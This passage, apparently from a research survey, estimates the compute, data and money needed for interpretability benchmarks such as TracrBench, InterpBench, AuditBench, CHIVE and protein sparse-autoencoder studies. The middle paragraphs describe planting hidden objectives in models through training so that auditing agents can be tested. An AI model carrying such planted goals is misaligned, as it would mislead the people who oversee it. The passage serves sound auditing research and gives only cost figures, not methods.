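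A compiled program also needs checking. Thurnherr and Scheurer ran each program and its compiled network on 1,000 inputs and compared the results with those of a Python version. This work only has to be done once, because anyone can now download the programs and networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing finished methods and not for developing new ones, because it is small and its weights are so different from trained ones. At 1–8 hours each, InterpBench's 86 networks would take between 86 and about 690 hours on one workstation chip.

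Planted objectives require more data and more testing. AuditBench used 40,000 documents for each of 14 behaviours, or 560,000 in total, plus the transcripts. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations with 896 runs each, or 11,648 runs in total. At 25,000 tokens per run, the agent wrote about 290 million tokens. This would cost about $7,300 at the price Karvonen and colleagues quote for Claude Opus, $25 per million output tokens, but the agent used a smaller and cheaper model. The estimate excludes the tokens the agent read and the computing needed to run target models with 70 billion weights.

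More realistic planting takes even more resources. Integrated DPO repeats a whole stage of a model's original training and needs the original data, which most developers do not publish. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilling from a DPO-trained teacher instead, because the resulting models are at least as hard to interpret and take a fraction of the resources to produce.

CHIVE avoids the cost of planting. Each investigation yields at most four test claims, so the 1,294 claims about Gemma required at least 324 investigations, or roughly $320 to $650 at the quoted rate of about $1 to $2 each. The actual cost is higher because some claims did not pass the quality checks. With Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator, successful investigations cost less than a tenth as much.

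Protein models are also inexpensive to start with, because the small ones are public and curators have already labelled the proteins in Swiss-Prot. The SAEs that Setlur and colleagues used have about as many weights as those recommended for SynthSAEBench, but were trained on 2.6 to 10 times as many samples. At the same training speed, each would take about 40 minutes to three and a half hours on an H100. The researchers kept the dataset small by reusing about 12 million amino acids 43 to 170 times.

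When a feature matches nothing in the database, experts have to work out what it might detect, and confirming the answer may take a laboratory experiment. None of the SAE studies on proteins reports what such a test costs, but the work can be extensive. Hibbs and colleagues had to test yeast strains for 283 genes, including the random controls, and CAFA's fourth round took five years.
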